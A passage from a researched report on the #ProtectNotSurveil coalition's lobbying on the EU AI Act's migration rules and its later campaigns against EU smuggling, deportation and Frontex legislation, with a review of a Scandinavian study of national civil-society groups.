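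The sequence of texts is better evidence. Benifei and Tudorache's *Draft report* (2022), written by the Parliament's two lead negotiators, contained no migration amendments, according to EDRi. The joint amendments followed 19 days later, in May. By June 2023 the Parliament had listed forecasting and border surveillance as high-risk, extended the listing on asylum applications to the "veracity of evidence", and brought the databases under the Act. All four changes were in the joint amendments, some in similar words. Members or their staff therefore probably worked from the coalition's text, though the sequence cannot show why a majority voted for it.

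Other campaigns probably did more than the coalition to secure the bans. The Fund credits the ban on facial recognition in public places largely to EDRi's Reclaim Your Face and Access Now's #BanBS, and reports that, at public events, Brando Benifei acknowledged their role. EU data protection authorities had called for a ban on biometric categorisation in June 2021, almost a year before the joint amendments.

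The Parliament refused most of the migration-specific bans the coalition asked for. It did not ban predictive analytics, and it rejected a separate ban on profiling migrants. In its response to the June vote, reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic vote in the European Parliament*, Access Now praised the text as a whole but criticised the lack of bans in migration. The coalition's influence was therefore probably greatest on the high-risk list. The final negotiations kept border surveillance, one of the two main additions to that list, but dropped the other, forecasting.

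### When the rules apply

The bans adopted in 2024 have applied since 2 February 2025, including to migration authorities. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. Law enforcement systems are among those affected, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. Parliament and the Council also added bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

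The Act as adopted in 2024 gives older systems more time to comply. High-risk systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin have until 2 August 2030. AI components of Eurodac, ETIAS and the other large databases have until 31 December 2030 if they enter service before 2 August 2027. The bans in Article 5 already apply to these systems.

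## The coalition beside the wider AI Act campaign, and after the law passed

EDRi coordinated the wider AI Act coalition and helped lead #ProtectNotSurveil, and Access Now and PICUM drafted texts for both. The wider coalition worked largely through joint statements, which a small group wrote and many more organisations signed. It issued a general statement in November 2021, seven months after the Commission's proposal, and another in July 2023, as the trilogues began. Trilogues are the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text. The coalition issued a statement on police and migration technology in September 2023, while the trilogues were under way.

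The table shows how many of the 15 organisations on #ProtectNotSurveil's March 2024 member list signed each statement. Some had not yet joined the coalition when they signed.

| | November 2021 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The whole Act | The whole Act | Police, migration and security uses |
| Drafters | Ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and PICUM | Thirteen, including the same four, Amnesty International and ECNL | None named |
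| Entries on the list | 124 | 150 | 115 |
| Bans specific to migration | Profiling and risk assessment | The same, plus forecasts used to stop migration | The same as July, plus remote biometric identification in border areas and around detention sites |
| #ProtectNotSurveil members | 14 | 15 | 11 |

The totals are approximate. The European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021) reported 115 organisations on launch day. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives 119 besides EDRi, but its list has 124 entries, so groups evidently kept signing. The July 2023 list, in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, repeats at least two organisations. The September list, in Amnesty International's *EU policymakers*, has nearly 20 individuals, including Derya Ozkul and Jan Tobias Muehlberg of #ProtectNotSurveil.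 EDRi and Access Now come first on that otherwise alphabetical list, so they probably led the writing.

### What the two coalitions shared

The general position included migration by November 2021, when the migration working group was still meeting ad hoc. The signatories wanted to ban AI that profiles migrants or assesses their risk, and to end the exemption for the EU's databases. This may be because PICUM was one of the drafters. The signatories did not yet mention migration forecasts or surveillance equipment at borders.

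The working group covered both in its amendments of May 2022, and the wider coalition later took them up. The July 2023 statement includes the ban on forecasts used to stop people from migrating, and links its migration demands to EDRi's post about the December 2022 open letter. It also links other demands to specialists' work, such as a European Disability Forum paper on accessibility and a paper on predictive policing by Fair Trials, a criminal justice group. In practice, the wider coalition was a set of specialist groups, including the migration group, that shared a summary of their demands.

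In September 2023 the signatories made far more detailed demands. They wanted hand-held biometric scanners, drones, thermal cameras and migration forecasting on the high-risk list, and they opposed exempting police and migration authorities from public registration or human oversight. BVMN, ENAR, Equinox and the Refugee Law Lab did not sign, but this is weak evidence that they disagreed, since the annex cites BVMN's research on border technology.

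The wider coalition worked on many subjects that #ProtectNotSurveil left to others. Its drafters in 2021 included ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, and its demands covered accessibility for disabled people and the energy use of AI. By July 2023 it was also opposing a clause that would let developers decide whether their own systems were risky enough to regulate.

The wider coalition defended the fundamental rights of everyone affected by AI, with migrants as one group among several, while #ProtectNotSurveil increasingly questioned border control itself. Not every consumer group or trade union would have endorsed that position. The 2021 signatories had allowed for such differences. In a closing note, they called their text a "baseline agreement" and remained free to take more specific and extensive positions elsewhere.

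Reclaim Your Face, EDRi's campaign, opposed biometric surveillance of anyone. #ProtectNotSurveil covered every technology used on one group of people, so the two overlapped on facial recognition at borders. In July 2023 the wider coalition asked for a ban in "publicly accessible spaces", a phrase that left lawmakers room to exclude the border, as they eventually did. The September statement, which links to both campaigns' websites, removed that ambiguity by naming border areas and the surroundings of detention centres.

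After the law passed, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) still treated the alliances as separate in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, a report by ECNL for the European AI & Society Fund. They wanted #ProtectNotSurveil to keep coordinating work on migration. For biometrics, they suggested building on Reclaim Your Face, especially in countries where governments were moving to authorise remote identification.

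### The divide over advanced AI

All three alliances were on the same side of a wider divide among groups lobbying on the Act. Fenner's conference paper *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (2026) compares the arguments of two very active organisations. According to Fenner, traditional digital rights groups saw threats to fundamental rights as the most pressing problem, while newer, US-based groups that specialise in AI mainly wanted to reduce existential and systemic risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to society as a whole. Fenner thinks one view is likely to win out because civil society has so little room to influence the EU.

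Iwańska and colleagues took the digital rights side and warned that organisations with "longtermist" views, which give great weight to humanity's distant future, were drawing policymakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes. They advised funders to take this concern into account. This is one side's opinion of the other, since ECNL is a member of #ProtectNotSurveil.

The signatures suggest that the divide was less rigid at first. The Future of Life Institute, a US organisation best known for its warnings about advanced AI, signed the November 2021 statement, which included demands on migration. It is not on either of the 2023 lists of signatories. It may have moved away from the coalition, or it may not have been asked to sign. Neither camp's view clearly won in the Act, which gave each something by including bans and high-risk rules as well as extra evaluations for the most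 capable general-purpose models.

#ProtectNotSurveil's organisers described a dispute with fellow digital rights campaigners who doubted that they should work on migration. Fenner's division doesn't capture this dispute either.

### From one law to migration surveillance

Several members had worked together on other EU plans before the Act passed. In 2023 nine of them, including the four original coordinators, signed Statewatch's *Submission to European Commission consultation on security-related information sharing* as individual organisations. They criticised a plan to exchange data between frontline officers in the EU and in partner countries.

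From April 2024 they used the coalition's name for this kind of work. Four weeks after the Parliament's vote on the AI Act, Access Now published a joint statement on the Migration Pact, which the coalition expected to bring in "a deadly new era of digital surveillance". The Pact passed, and its rules on screening new arrivals were due to apply from 12 June 2026, according to Frontex (2026).

The coalition also changed how it described itself. Its early website presented a group working on the AI Act. By the time of its spring 2024 interview with the European AI & Society Fund, its mission was to challenge "the use of digital technologies at different levels of European Union policies". Widening the work made practical sense because the AI Act regulates tools, while other laws govern which data authorities collect about migrants and who may see them. Even if the coalition had won all its demands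 on the Act, the EU's fingerprint databases would have remained.

The coalition continued some work on the AI Act. EDRi lists, under the coalition's hashtag, an appeal by more than 25 organisations and experts to the Commission's AI Office. They wanted the Commission's guidelines on the Act to make fundamental rights the basis for enforcement, and criticised how the Commission had run the consultation. Once the law's text was settled, guidelines were one of the few remaining ways to keep its exceptions narrow. The effect of the appeal is unknown.

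The coalition's next big campaign was against two laws on migrant smuggling that the Commission had proposed in November 2023. One would update the EU's criminal penalties for smuggling, and the other would give more powers to Europol, the EU's police agency. Statewatch reported that in February 2025 the coalition called for both to be rejected, arguing that they would criminalise people on the move instead of protecting them. In Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice's *Stop criminalising migration in the Facilitator's Package law*, Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi objected to turning "NSA-style surveillance capabilities" against migrants and human rights defenders.

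The Parliament's civil liberties committee later cut back the Europol proposal, though the coalition complained that the agency would still gain power and money. According to EDRi, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had broken transparency rules and had not justified the "urgency" it cited for skipping public consultation and a full impact assessment. The finding supports critics' complaint about how the Commission prepared the law, but it does not settle whether Europol should have the powers, and the Ombudsman cannot block legislation.

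### Deportations and Frontex

In March 2025 the Commission proposed a Return Regulation, which would set common EU rules for deporting people without a right to stay. Statewatch's *Proposed deportation law fuels "far-right narratives" and should be withdrawn* (2025) contains the coalition's June response, signed by 12 members. Two of them, the Hermes Center from Italy and the SHARE Foundation from Serbia, were not on the 2024 member lists.

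The signatories objected that authorities could send health and criminal records to countries with weak data protection, and that deportation orders would go into the Schengen Information System, where thousands of police officers could see them. They also expected that a new duty to detect undocumented people would encourage racial profiling with mobile biometric devices. The objections about data rest on specific articles of the draft, while the one about profiling is a prediction of how the police would carry out the duty.

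The coalition demanded "the end of the deportation regime and its digitalisation" and asked the Commission to withdraw the law. Members also campaigned under their own names. In February 2026, PICUM coordinated a call for rejection by more than 100 organisations, according to EMN Belgium's *More than 100 organisations call for rejection of proposed EU Return Regulation* (2026). Statewatch's *Joint statement condemning EU law enabling home raids, policing of public services* lists 88 signatories opposed to immigration raids and surveillance, which may be an earlier count for the same text.

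They lost. The regulation entered into force on 16 October 2026, according to the Commission announcement in Europalov's *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law.

This campaign differed from the one on the AI Act, where the drafters had offered eight amendments and the Parliament could accept some of them. The members evidently thought no amendment could make a deportation law acceptable. That position is consistent with their aims, but it gives a sympathetic negotiator less to work with and leaves the coalition with few gains if the law passes.

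The coalition took a similar position on Frontex. Six members contributed to the coalition's *#ProtectNotSurveil answer to the European Commission's call for evidence* (2025), which responded to plans for a new Frontex mandate. They opposed looser data protection rules, wanted the agency to have much less influence over EU-funded research, and rejected any new oversight structure that would merely legitimise its current practices. EDRi's *ProtectNotSurveil coalition raises alarm about EU's Frontex expansion plans* (2025) adds that the agency's budget had grown from €6 million to €922 million over 20 years.

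Their best evidence concerned "debriefing interviews", in which Frontex officers question people who have just crossed a border. Article 90 of Frontex's current rules allows it to process data for fighting crime only about people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to suspect. In 2022, an audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for EU bodies, found that Frontex had systematically collected information in these interviews and sent all of it to Europol in bulk, without assessing whether this was strictly necessary. The watchdog reprimanded Frontex in January 2025. The coalition therefore argued that the law was clear enough and that Frontex had broken it.

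The Commission presented its proposal on 27 October 2026, which goes against most of what the coalition had asked for. Frontex would monitor public social media posts, buy AI-enabled tools on behalf of national governments and help carry out deportations from one non-EU country to another. Its standing corps would grow to 30,000 officers, including a reserve of 17,000 who would stay with national authorities until needed.

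The coalition responded on 19 November 2026 with EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026). According to the coalition, the proposal would write the debriefing interviews into law, let Europol routinely consult personal data from Frontex, and almost double the agency's budget to nearly €12 billion for 2028–2034. In a legal analysis, *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation*, Salzano (2026) also finds a significant expansion of powers and raises serious concerns about fundamental rights and oversight.

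Some of the coalition's language goes too far. The coalition compares the future Frontex to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, but the Commission describes an agency that assists national governments, which would remain mainly responsible for borders and returns. The coalition also warns of "extrajudicial powers to police the internet", because Frontex would seek "trusted flagger" status under EU platform law. Platforms must prioritise a trusted flagger's reports, but they still decide whether to remove the content. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the proposal.

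### Can the work continue at national level?

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, so campaigners also need groups that can work in individual countries. In Amnesty International's *Advocacy Briefing for Defending the Rights of Refugees, Asylum Seekers, and Migrants* (2025), Amnesty and four other members adapted the coalition's recommendations for activists lobbying states, companies and international organisations. Research from Scandinavia suggests that many groups lack both the time and the knowledge to act on such a briefing.

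In *Civil society and the (im)possibilities of algorithmic contestation in migration governance*, Eneva and Mora-Gámez (2025) studied groups in Sweden and Norway. They began by looking for Scandinavian names among the signatories and partners of #ProtectNotSurveil and EDRi, and found few. Between October and December 2024 they interviewed four people from three organisations. They also followed the websites, newsletters and social media of these and other groups, attended online events and read campaigners' reports.

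The digital rights groups had the technical knowledge but tended to present surveillance as a threat to everyone. One promoted the Reclaim Your Face campaign but passed on news about asylum law without comment. Migrant solidarity groups knew that the technology could harm the people they helped, but appeals, deportations and housing took up their time, and money for this work was already getting harder to find. "Anna" (a pseudonym), a senior employee at a Norwegian anti-racist organisation, relied on PICUM to follow the Migration Pact. She said groups like hers had been "caught off guard" by the technology.

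Another Norwegian organisation, which campaigns on economic inequality, had members with the technical skills to analyse bills. Its leaders complained that the country's new digitalisation ministry had largely shut civil society out. Eneva and Mora-Gámez also say that high trust in public institutions and a general belief that digitalisation is good make it harder to mobilise people against a government system.

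The study is small, and the researchers do not present it as representative. Three of the four interviewees worked with Norwegian organisations, and Norway is not in the EU. The researchers observed Swedish migrant groups only online, so they may have missed work that the groups do not publicise. Conditions also differ elsewhere. The researchers cite Homo Digitalis in Greece as a group that combines litigation with public campaigning.

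Still, the study helps to explain why a Brussels coalition cannot simply hand its work over to national groups. The people who understand the technology and those who know the migrants are often not in contact with each other. When the inequality campaigners invited Anna's organisation to an event on AI and discrimination, Anna first replied that it did not work on the subject. Anna accepted after realising that the organisation could contribute its knowledge of discrimination, and came away wanting to work more closely with the campaigners.
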